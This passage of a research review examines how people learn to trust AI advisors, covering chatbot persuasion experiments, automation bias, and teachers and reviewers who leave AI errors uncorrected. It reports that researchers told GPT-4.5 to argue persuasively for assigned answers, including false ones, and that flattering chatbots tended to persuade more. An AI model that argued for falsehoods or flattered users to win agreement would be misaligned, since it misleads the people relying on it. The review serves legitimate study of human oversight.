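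Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in three experiments in which participants judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that participants answered correctly about 70% of the time. After each answer, participants heard one of several fictional advisors and could revise their answer. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest heard no tone.

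In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisors' errors were independent of the participants'. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and each appeared 100 times. The more accurate advisors had more influence, even among participants who received no feedback. Participants also rated them as more competent, although this difference was not quite significant in the group without feedback. Feedback had no detectable effect on how well people told the advisors apart, but with 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one.

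The second experiment, also with 46 participants, used advisors like the last two in the table and two others. Without feedback, participants rated the advisors who agreed with them as more competent, regardless of accuracy. Accuracy still had a small effect on how far they followed the advice, which would happen if they gave more weight to agreement on answers they were sure of. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but participants still preferred advisors who agreed with them over equally accurate ones who didn't.

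In the third experiment, all the advisors had the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement. They differed only in whether they tended to agree when participants were confident or when they were unsure. Without feedback, participants relied most on the advisor who tended to agree with their confident answers, though the difference between him and one of the other two advisors was not significant. With feedback, they relied on him least, which was sensible because he gave them less new information.

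Pescetelli and Yeung simulated networks of people who learn whom to trust in this way. Without feedback, people who shared a bias came to trust one another and distrust everyone else. Poor performers were also worse at telling good advisors from bad, as the formula predicts. When a person's own accuracy is 50%, 2a − 1 is zero, so agreement carries no information about the advisor. The method is therefore weakest on questions people find hard, which are mostly the ones they seek advice on.

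### A chatbot that was always right, or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether people learn how accurate a chatbot is. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students at a US university answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of them with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered again.

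The advisor was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI language model. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had been very unsure of. The model always argued against the student's first answer, and it was right for about half the students.

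The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that students never learned the correct answers. The table shows how many adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Experiment 1, with feedback | Experiment 2, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

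With feedback, students followed the chatbot less if it had always been wrong than if it had always been right. How much they followed a chatbot with a mixed record did not differ significantly from either. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no difference.

The 61% is striking because an advisor who is right 90% of the time would make four errors in a row only once in 10,000 tries. Also, when a reliably wrong advisor answers a two-choice question, the right answer is the one the advisor didn't give, which in this case was the student's own. The students had noticed the problem, and rated this chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. But their average confidence in their first answers was only 21%, so they had little reason to keep them. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

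The second experiment's design removed the signal that people would have used to learn about an advisor without feedback, which may explain why its result seems to contradict the finding that they can. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose questions that the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. A chatbot that was always right agreed with her two correct answers, and one that was always wrong agreed with her two wrong answers, so she saw either chatbot agree with her twice and disagree twice. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prevented learning.

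A natural mix of questions would hardly have helped these students. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. By the formula above, someone who is right 55% of the time agrees with a perfect advisor on 55% of questions and with an always-wrong advisor on 45% of them, a gap too small for anyone to detect in four conversations.

People can also judge an advisor from the advice itself. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants seem to have learned something about their advisors without feedback, possibly because 1450 is obviously a poor guess for the date of the US constitution, or because a very wide range of dates shows that the advisor knows little. A chatbot can make a bad answer sound plausible by explaining it at length, but students in the second experiment often resisted false claims when they were confident. In the first four conversations,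 when the chatbot disagreed with them, students adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong.

That resistance did not carry over to the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. Their ratings did change slightly, and they thought the accurate chatbot had made fewer errors than the other two, but they didn't act on this judgment.

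### Feedback and the unexpected error

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed in other ways. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. Half had conversations with the chatbot, and the other half saw only a one-line message stating its answer. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Every figure in this table is therefore a rate of over-reliance.

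| Form of advice | Feedback | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | no | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message | yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message | no | 19% | 16% |

Whether trust matched accuracy again depended on feedback. Without feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive (48%) than the one that had always been right (38%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

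In conversations, feedback did not reduce students' over-reliance overall. It lowered over-reliance on the chatbot with the bad record from 48% to 21%, but raised it from 38% to 67% for the one with the good record. Averaged over the two records, students accepted the wrong answer about 43% of the time without feedback and 44% with it. Feedback taught them which chatbot to trust, but not how to recognise a wrong answer from one they trusted. It would still help in ordinary use, because a chatbot with a good record is usually right, but users who trust it with good reason are also more likely to accept its errors.

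Jones and colleagues conclude from the four experiments that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first table fits this conclusion well, since students without feedback were already about as easy to persuade as those who had seen a perfect record. The third experiment fits less well, because the rise from 38% to 67% is too large to attribute to chance in groups of roughly 50. A good record apparently does build trust when people start out confident in their own answers.

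A good record also made the one-line messages more persuasive, although they offered no arguments and no chance to build a relationship. On the main measure, the record mattered about as much for messages as for conversations, so people may have been learning how reliable a signal was without forming any personal trust in the chatbot. A second measure, the change in students' confidence, gives less clear evidence, because the record affected it about twice as much in conversations as in messages.

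### Chatbots and human advisors with the same record

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, with human advisors. They recruited US adults online, 263 of whom served as decision-makers. Everyone received feedback, and the advisor had been right either every time or half the time. Across all conversations, the decision-maker's final answer was the one assigned to the advisor 83% of the time when the advisor was the chatbot and 65% when it was a human.

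The human advisors were other participants, who had no special knowledge of the questions and had to defend a position at short notice. About half the time, they had to argue against their own answer. The chatbot's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. The researchers referred to both only as "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the chatbot correctly judged that it was an AI.

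A good record reliably increased people's acceptance of advice from the chatbot, but not from human advisors. In the last conversation, people adopted the chatbot's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, not a reliable difference. People noticed that the accurate humans had made fewer errors, but didn't rate them as more reliable. One possible reason is that the humans explained even correct answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. People who hear a false explanation, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", may not give the advisor much credit for choosing the right answer.

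Across the four experiments, people resisted false claims better when they were confident in their answers. In the statistical model that Jones and colleagues fitted, a chatbot is about equally persuasive whether or not it argues for the truth when the user is 50% confident in her answer. At 90% confidence, a true claim has an advantage of about 17 percentage points over a false one. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who described themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not. Chatbots that flattered the user tended to be more persuasive, though the researchers did not vary flattery experimentally.

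People were also poor at working out why the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, students who had seen it fail every time lost trust in its competence, but they thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors and that someone had told it to mislead them. These explanations call for different responses, because an advisor with poor knowledge will probably be wrong at random, while one trying to mislead may be wrong when the advice matters most.

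Several features of these experiments limit how far the results apply to everyday use. Three of the four used students from one university. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half of them right, and nobody was rewarded for accuracy. Each person had five short conversations in a single session, much less experience than a regular user has. Most importantly, the chatbot was instructed to defend its answer. Without that instruction, a chatbot may argue for a wrong answer less forcefully, or drop it when the user objects. On the other hand, four wrong answers out of four is about as clear a warning as anyone could get. If people can't detect that without feedback, they are unlikely to notice that a real system is right 85% of the time rather than 95%.

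### How trust falls and recovers after an error

Most AI systems that people actually use are right most of the time, so the more common situation is an occasional error in a good record. Psychologists often describe how people learn from such a record with a simple rule:

new trust = old trust + r × (outcome − old trust)

Here the outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r is the speed of learning. Trust changes more when the outcome is further from what the person expected. If her trust is 0.9 and r is 0.2, an error lowers it to 0.72, while a right answer would raise it only to 0.92. After the error, she needs to see five right answers before her trust is back to 0.9. High trust therefore falls quickly and recovers slowly, even though r is the same for right and wrong advice.

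The rule also gives more weight to recent events. Suppose a system makes one error in 14 answers. Her trust ends at 0.98 if the error comes first and at 0.80 if it comes last. Someone who based trust on the share of right answers would end at 13/14, or 0.93, in both cases.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, ran an experiment of this form with 364 people. Participants played either a military operator looking for security threats or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. They watched an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI made one error, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The error was serious or minor and came first, last or somewhere in between. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

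Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last. It was 3.35 when a minor error came last, so a late error did not in itself lower trust much. Averaged over serious and minor errors, trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, a much smaller difference than the learning rule predicts with the values above. One participant said the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". The size of a mistake is a reasonable ground for distrust if errors have serious consequences, but the rule gives all errors the same weight.

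The damage from a late, serious error was clear only in the military version. When Freel and colleagues left out the participants who had seen no errors, the evidence that the effect of timing depended on severity weakened (p = 0.08). Earlier experiments with robots had also given conflicting results. Some found that late failures hurt trust most, while others found that serious early failures did.

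This is also only indirect evidence that trust recovers. Each participant rated the AI once, at the end, so the experiment didn't track anyone's trust over time. Some moderators wrote that the AI seemed bad after the first image but that they later came to think well of it, while people in the military version tended to stay wary after a serious early error. Because participants only watched the AI, the experiment also can't show whether they would have followed its next recommendation.

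The learning rule is a general textbook form, and researchers studying AI advice have fitted their own models. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), Cooper, Lim and colleagues asked people online to detect deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings made with AI. Participants received an AI's advice either while deciding or after a first judgment. The advice improved their detection, and its timing made no difference to their performance. In the fitted model, their willingness to agree with the AI changed during the task, depending on how capable they expected it to be. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment with 400 people, whose dependence on a deepfake detector varied with the results it gave and with how risky they thought the decision was.

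People can also wrongly apply what they learn from an advisor's error on one task to a different task. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people predicted how much water two fictional crops needed. One crop was easy to predict because participants had a hint about what mattered, and the other was hard. Participants saw the AI's past errors for each crop separately and practised with feedback for ten rounds. In ten further rounds, they could leave either prediction to the AI. They earned more for more accurate predictions.

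In both conditions, the AI predicted the easy crop as accurately as possible, with a typical error of around 3 units, compared with 8 or 9 for participants. But people trusted it less with the easy crop when it made large errors on the hard one. The share of easy predictions they left to the AI fell from 46% to 35% in one version of the experiment and from 52% to 41% in the other. The AI's errors on the hard crop gave them no new information about its accuracy on the easy crop, for which they had already seen 30 of its predictions.

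The effect was the opposite for the hard crop, which people became more willing to leave to the AI after it made errors on the easy one. They may have come to see it as a specialist, or its failures on the easy crop may have made its success on the hard one stand out. Either way, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that people simply learn how accurate a system is. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so a user who notices a mistake about her home town might stop trusting it with arithmetic, or the reverse.

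### Where feedback arrives in real decisions

These experiments support the claim that experience corrects misplaced trust only when people soon find out whether the advice was right. Even then, they learn about the advisor in general and may still accept its next error. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, feedback is often delayed, mixed up with other causes or absent. The table gives examples, a few of which are theirs.

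| Decision | What the person finds out |
|---|---|
| Following a navigation app | Within the hour, whether she arrived, but not whether another route was faster |
| Running code from a chatbot | At once, whether it runs, but perhaps not whether it fails in rare cases |
| Approving a loan | After months or years, and only for applicants who got the money |
| Changing diet, career or investments | After years, along with the effects of everything else that happened |
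| Reading a chest X-ray | Often nothing definite, because most chest diseases have no conclusive test |
| Interpreting history, a quarrel or a political question | Nothing that settles the matter |

In the loan example, the decision also determines what the person can learn. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting 100 applicants, of whom 60 would have repaid. If the loan officer follows its advice, she never learns about those 60 errors. She sees only how the approved applicants turn out, and if most of them repay, the AI's record looks excellent. The more she trusts the system, the fewer of its wrong rejections she can discover. An officer who distrusted it and lent to some of the rejected applicants anyway would see whether they repaid.

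Feedback about a person can be misleading for a similar reason. If a job applicant follows a chatbot's advice about her CV and doesn't get an interview, the advice may have been bad, or there may have been 300 other applicants. The two-advisor calculation earlier in this section assumed that each outcome showed plainly whether the advice was right, and even then ten outcomes left a good chance of ranking the advisors wrongly or not at all. If outcomes depend partly on luck, she needs many more of them to judge the advice, and most people don't apply for that many jobs.

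A user can get feedback on a chatbot's accuracy by asking it questions she already knows the answers to. She learns how accurate it is on subjects she knows well, where she needs it least. The crop experiment suggests that she may then use this result to judge its accuracy on other subjects, whether or not it is equally good at them. Her conclusion may also go out of date, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or appearance.

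## Whether trust in an AI leaves its errors uncorrected

When people learn the outcome of a decision late or never, they have to catch bad advice before acting on it. Many organisations rely on a person to review an AI system's proposed grade, diagnosis or credit decision before it takes effect. Trust in the system could weaken this safeguard. In the chatbot experiments, students who received feedback accepted more wrong answers from a chatbot with a good record. But those students had to rely on what they knew, whereas a reviewer usually has evidence to check, such as a scan or an exam paper.

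### How an error gets past a reviewer

Suppose an AI proposes which invoices a company should pay, and an accountant approves its proposals. She may approve a wrong proposal because she never opens the invoice, or because she opens it and overlooks the mistake. She may also notice that the amount looks wrong but assume that the AI has information she doesn't. Or she may think the payment is the AI's responsibility and that it isn't her place to correct it.

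A sense that the AI is responsible can stop her from opening the invoice or from overruling the system, so it affects more than one step. To correct an error she has to check the proposal, notice the problem and then act on it:

share of errors corrected = share checked × share of those noticed × share of those overruled

If a reviewer checks 80% of an AI system's wrong proposals, notices the error in 75% of those, and overrules the system on 90% of the errors she notices, she corrects 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9, or 54%, of the wrong proposals. If she comes to trust the system more and checks only 60%, the share she corrects falls to about 40%. It would also fall to about 40% if she still checked 80% but overruled the system on only two thirds of the errors she noticed. Her approvals alone wouldn't show whether she was checking fewer proposals or trusting the system over her own judgment when she noticed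 an error.

Trust can plausibly affect all three steps, but noticing an error also depends on whether the reviewer knows enough to recognise it. An accountant who doesn't know the tax rules will miss a tax error no matter how suspicious she is.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied these problems in aircraft cockpits long before people took advice from chatbots. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes how automation turned pilots from active controllers into monitors who had to step in when the machine couldn't handle a situation. The cockpit research gave us the terms "automation bias", which means following an automated recommendation instead of doing one's own checking, and "complacency", which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works.

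In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer that signaled when to act and was usually right. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who had only the gauges. The researchers called these misses omission errors. Many students also made commission errors, which meant following the computer's wrong instructions although the gauges contradicted them.

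Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both. Experts and novices alike watch a reliable system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. A pilot may look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, so a record that someone looked at the evidence doesn't prove that they checked it.

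Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a check takes two minutes, the system is wrong once in 100 cases, and the reviewer notices three quarters of the errors she checks. She then spends about four and a half hours for each error she finds. That time is well spent if the errors are missed cancers, but probably not if they are misspelt street names. Calling a reviewer complacent therefore requires evidence that she checks less than the risk justifies.

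People also follow wrong advice from other people. To find out whether AI differs in this respect, researchers have to present the same wrong advice as coming from a human and from an AI, much as Logg and colleagues did with nearly correct estimates.

### Experts who receive wrong or unhelpful advice

Expertise may not protect professionals from an AI's errors, even though they should be better than students at recognizing mistakes. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made worse diagnoses when the AI was uncertain. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers who have studied safety-critical work since 2020, argues that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse across disciplines.

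An AI can mislead experts, such as fingerprint examiners, without making any definite claim. Automated systems give examiners a list of candidate prints, with the most likely match at the top. According to research that Pearson and colleagues cite, examiners wrongly declare more matches near the top of the list and miss more true matches further down. They seem to treat a candidate's position as evidence about the prints themselves.

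Using an AI may also make people check less in general. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues compared teams of researchers who looked for errors in published studies with and without AI assistance. In the 2025 working paper, teams without AI found significantly more major errors than teams with it. In a later version, Brodeur and colleagues report that AI assistance left most other outcomes about the same and brought no measurable advantage. The difference in major errors fits the idea that people search less when a machine helps them, although the AI could also have taken up time the researchers would have spent reading. It isn't automation bias in the strict sense, because the errors were in the studies and not in the AI's output.

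None of these results shows whether experts treat an AI's mistake differently from a colleague's.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this directly in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, who averaged about 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in her own subject, with a checklist that marked each of five answers as correct or incorrect. She also saw a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Then she gave her own grade.

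The grade of 5 was always wrong. The work deserved an 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct, and a 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 in place had an error of 3 points.

| | Harsh grade (fair grade 8) | Lenient grade (fair grade 2) |
|---|---|---|
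| Number of teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Average remaining error, grade from a colleague | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average remaining error, grade from an AI | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Raw difference (AI minus colleague) | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Adjusted difference | 0.300 | −0.108 |
| 95% confidence interval of the adjusted difference | 0.104 to 0.496 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error uncorrected when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. The reported 22% increase is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by the error left under the colleague label. The raw averages differ by only about 14%.

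Adjusting for teachers' characteristics is legitimate and can make an estimate more precise, but here it also makes the estimated effect larger. The estimate rises from 0.20 without adjustment to 0.26 after adjusting for county and subject, and to 0.30 after adding age, education and other characteristics. If the unadjusted estimate had the same margin of error as the 0.26, its confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.43, which includes zero. The AI label probably did make a difference in the harsh case, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

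Goulas and colleagues detected no difference between the labels for lenient grades, but the interval is wide and includes an effect as large as the one they found for harsh grades. Showing that the direction of the error matters requires comparing the two effects with each other. The two adjusted estimates differ by about 0.41. If they are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 0.28, and the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.15). Goulas and colleagues report that the difference was significant in a model that combined both versions. Such a model can be more precise, but the contrast between harsh and lenient errors still needs a replication.

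Most of the error that teachers left didn't depend on the suggested grade coming from an AI. They left 46% of the 3-point error when a harsh grade came from a colleague and 53% when it came from an AI. They left more of the error when the grade was lenient, 64% with a colleague and 60% with an AI, perhaps because they dislike lowering a student's grade. No group graded the same work without a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from seeing a 5.

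### Whether perceived competence explains the result

Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers left the harsh AI grade in place because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. After grading, teachers used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate whoever had given the grade of 5 on ability, responsibility, intent, fairness and how well they understood the reasons for the grade. In a mediation analysis, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300-point effect, or 73%, and perceived responsibility accounted for 0.143, or about 47%.

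These shares add up to 120%, so they can't be separate parts of the effect. Teachers who thought well of the grader in one respect tended to think well of it in others, so each calculation counts some of the same general opinion. The percentages are also a little too high. In each mediation model, the part of the effect that passes through the rating and the remaining part total about 0.34, not 0.30, which makes the shares 64% and 42%.

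A more serious problem is that the ratings came after the decision, as in some of the experiments with human advisors, so the grades may have influenced the ratings. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive for this reason.

There is also a contradiction in the explanation. An effect that passes through perceived ability is the product of two quantities:

effect through ability = change in rated ability due to the AI label × change in remaining error per point of rated ability

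Goulas and colleagues say that the AI label was associated with higher rated ability, and that higher rated ability was associated with a larger remaining error. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient version. If, for example, the AI label lowered rated ability by 1 point, and each point of rated ability was associated with 0.2 more remaining error, the label should have reduced the remaining error by 0.2 through this path. They found an increase of about that size instead.

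The result could be positive if teachers who rated the harsh grader as less able corrected less of its error, but that would be strange and the opposite of what the researchers propose. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics is unlikely to reverse the difference in ratings, because the researchers assigned the labels at random. The article doesn't reconcile the two statements, and the same problem applies to responsibility, on which teachers also rated the AI lower.

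Goulas and colleagues point out that the AI's disadvantage in rated ability was smaller in the harsh version, and suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou says, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." But teachers still rated the harsh AI below the harsh human colleague, and their ratings of the AI hardly differed between the harsh and lenient versions. The gap narrowed mainly because they rated the human colleague lower when the colleague was harsh.

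This suggests that teachers may instead have been especially willing to overrule a colleague who seemed unfair to a student, and had no such reaction to a machine. The AI label would then leave more error uncorrected even if no one trusted the AI more than usual. The experiment had no group in which the grade came from an unnamed source, so it can't distinguish deference to the AI from disapproval of the colleague.

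### Missed errors or deference

The article's title is about why experts "miss" an AI's errors, but the error in this experiment was easy to spot. The checklist already showed which answers were correct, so a teacher only had to count them and give two points for each. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates measure deference to a source, not the ability to find an error when the evidence is unclear.

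Even so, deference isn't the only possible explanation. Some teachers may not have read the checklist carefully, since half of them finished the whole 21-question survey in 7.2 minutes or less and a wrong grade didn't affect a real student. If they read less because of the AI label, that would be complacency. Others may have thought the incorrect answer revealed a serious misunderstanding and deserved a larger deduction. The results held when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point, but a teacher who thought the work was worth a 6 would not have been deferring.

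Asking each teacher how many answers were correct would help. A teacher who says "four" and still gives a 5 has seen the evidence and disregarded it, while one who doesn't know probably didn't check.

The average error also doesn't show how many teachers changed their behaviour. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or restored the 8, a difference of 0.30 would mean that the AI label increased the share who kept the 5 by 10 percentage points. If they had all chosen a grade in between, it could mean that each gave a grade about 0.3 points lower. Monash Business School describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction, which fits the first case better.

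Every suggested grade in the experiment was wrong. A teacher who distrusted all the suggestions would therefore have done well, and the results can't show whether teachers could tell good AI grades from bad ones. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) registers a further experiment that should help, because it measures how often teachers follow AI advice when it is accurate and when it is not.

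### Which teachers deferred, and whether this was new

The AI label had a larger estimated effect on some groups of teachers than on others. In the harsh version, it added 0.46 points of error among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a postgraduate degree, 0.49 among those who felt confident with technology and 0.53 among humanities teachers. The effect was small and not significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology and those in science and mathematics.

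A significant effect in one group and none in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues note that some of the confidence intervals overlap and advise caution. With so many ways of dividing the sample, some contrasts would probably look striking by chance.

*AI blind spot* describes younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. But each subgroup figure is the difference between the error teachers leave when a grade is labelled as an AI's and when it is labelled as a colleague's, so it doesn't show which teachers correct the AI least. Suppose younger teachers leave an error of 1.1 points when the grade comes from a colleague and 1.56 when it comes from an AI, while older teachers leave 1.7 in both cases. The label affects the younger teachers more, but they still correct the AI more than the older teachers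 do.

Goulas and colleagues also say that theirs is the first experimental evidence on whether experts can oversee and correct algorithmic input. But they cite a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which experts worked with AI predictions that were sometimes wrong. It is more defensible to call theirs the first experiment on whether teachers correct wrong grades that they believe an AI has given. Varying the direction of the error is also a contribution, because a reviewer who lets through only harsh mistakes will harm some people more than others.

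### Attitudes to AI among people checking its work

If trust leaves errors uncorrected, people who think well of AI should let more of its errors through. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online participants in the United States. The participants saw figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports, and said whether each was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors.

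Each participant checked ten figures. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group, and Beck and colleagues analysed only the other seven, four of which were wrong. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. This timing is an advantage over ratings collected afterwards.

Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. This is fairly direct evidence that people who trust AI more leave more of its errors uncorrected. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those favourable to AI.

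It is less clear that sceptics were better at finding errors. They also rejected more of the correct figures, so they may just have been more suspicious. Because four of the seven figures were wrong, being more suspicious would improve a reviewer's score. Anna and Ben, the invented reviewers from the start of this reference, are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but Anna accepts more of both. On Beck's seven figures, she would get about 61% right and Ben 70%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, Anna would do better than Ben. A company that picked sceptical reviewers because of this experiment could therefore get worse results if its AI was usually right.

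The researchers also did not assign participants' attitudes, and sceptical people may be more careful readers in general. The experiment had no condition in which the figures came from a person, so it can't show whether the sceptical participants would also have caught more of a human's mistakes.

The kind of error made a large difference. The table shows how often participants recognised each kind.

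| What was wrong with the figure | Participants who rejected it |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistake, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Correct figure for a different year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were in the instructions and at the bottom of every screen, but participants had to understand them to apply them. The same people saw all these errors, so a difference in trust can't explain why they caught most of one kind and missed most of another. They seem to have checked but failed to recognise the second kind. Their response to a figure that was right also suggests that they were checking. Seeing why it was right required specialist knowledge, and only 21% judged it correctly, whereas people who were deferring to the AI would have accepted it.

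Other results also suggest that carelessness wasn't the main problem. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect, though it was only £0.75. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds). Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no difference to how participants judged the rest. This agrees with the chatbot experiments, in which people learned little about an advisor's record without feedback.

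The effort of correcting errors may partly explain why some went uncorrected. Beck and colleagues asked some participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy didn't fall. A reviewer may accept a figure she half suspects is wrong if rejecting it means more work, whatever she thinks of AI.

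### Wrong guidance about faces, from people and from AI

Pearson and colleagues showed 295 people 80 photographs of faces, half of them real and half AI-generated. Each face came with guidance, which was right half the time. One group thought the guidance came from an AI, and the other thought it came from people. The researchers also measured participants' attitudes.

The AI group accepted about 45% of the wrong guidance and the human group about 42%, a difference that was not significant. The groups were about equally accurate, at 66% and 67%. In this experiment, there was no sign that people deferred more to an AI than to other humans.

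Across both groups, participants agreed with right guidance on 76% of faces and with wrong guidance on 43%. Pearson and colleagues infer that people used the guidance strategically. But someone who ignored the guidance and judged 67% of faces correctly, the baseline they took from an earlier study, would agree with right guidance 67% of the time and with wrong guidance 33% of the time. Her d′, which measures how well she distinguishes right guidance from wrong, would be 0.88, compared with 0.87 calculated from the participants' actual rates. The guidance apparently made people agree with it about 10 percentage points more often whether it was right or wrong, without making them any better at telling which it was.

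(The baseline itself is uncertain. In the earlier study, people had correctly judged the faces that Pearson and colleagues selected about 71% of the time. By that standard, the guidance made participants slightly worse.)

After the task, participants answered a questionnaire about AI. Those who disagreed more with negative statements, such as that AI is sinister, were worse at telling right guidance from wrong (they had a lower d′). In the AI group, one more point of disagreement on the five-point scale went with a d′ about 0.19 lower. For a typical member of that group, this would mean accepting about 49% of wrong guidance instead of 45%, and about 75% of right guidance instead of 77%.

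Pearson and colleagues' d′ measures how well people told right guidance from wrong, although they describe it as the ability to tell real faces from artificial ones. They counted a hit when a participant was right with right guidance, and a false alarm when she was wrong with wrong guidance. Counted this way, their measure of response bias reflects how readily people agreed with the guidance, and attitudes to AI had no significant effect on it. So people who liked AI weren't generally more willing to accept advice in this experiment, but they were worse at choosing which advice to accept. In Beck's experiment, by contrast, people with favourable attitudes accepted more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

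Cause and effect could also run the other way. Half of the AI's guidance was wrong, and people who were good at judging faces would have noticed more of its mistakes and could have come away with a lower opinion of AI. That would produce the pattern Pearson and colleagues found, and would explain why it appeared in the AI group but not in the human group, whose members had seen no AI make mistakes. The article reports no test of whether the relationship differed between the groups, so its suggestion that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed" to create bias is premature.

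Together, the two experiments make it likely that people who view AI favourably accept more of its errors. Beck's evidence is stronger because the attitudes came first. Neither experiment changed anyone's attitude, so neither can show how many errors people would catch if they trusted the AI less.

### Distrusting an AI and following it anyway

The Greek teachers seem to be the opposite case. They rated the AI less favourably than a colleague, yet corrected less of the AI's harsh error than of the colleague's. Asked afterwards about algorithmic grading in general, they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade (average −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5) and had doubts about its ethics (−1.33). Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying, "distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

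The averages don't support this conclusion about individuals, because teachers as a group can distrust AI and leave its errors in place even if the most distrustful among them correct the most. This happened in the lenient version, where teachers who rated the grader lower on ability, fairness and the other qualities corrected more of its error, although the ratings again came after the grades.

The teachers may also have distrusted the AI's moral judgment rather than its ability to count correct answers. Nearly half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. Among the written comments that expressed reservations about AI grading, three out of four concerned moral or ethical matters, such as whether an AI could take account of a student's illness or family circumstances. A teacher with such doubts could still assume that the AI adds up marks correctly. This can't be the whole explanation,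 because teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's.

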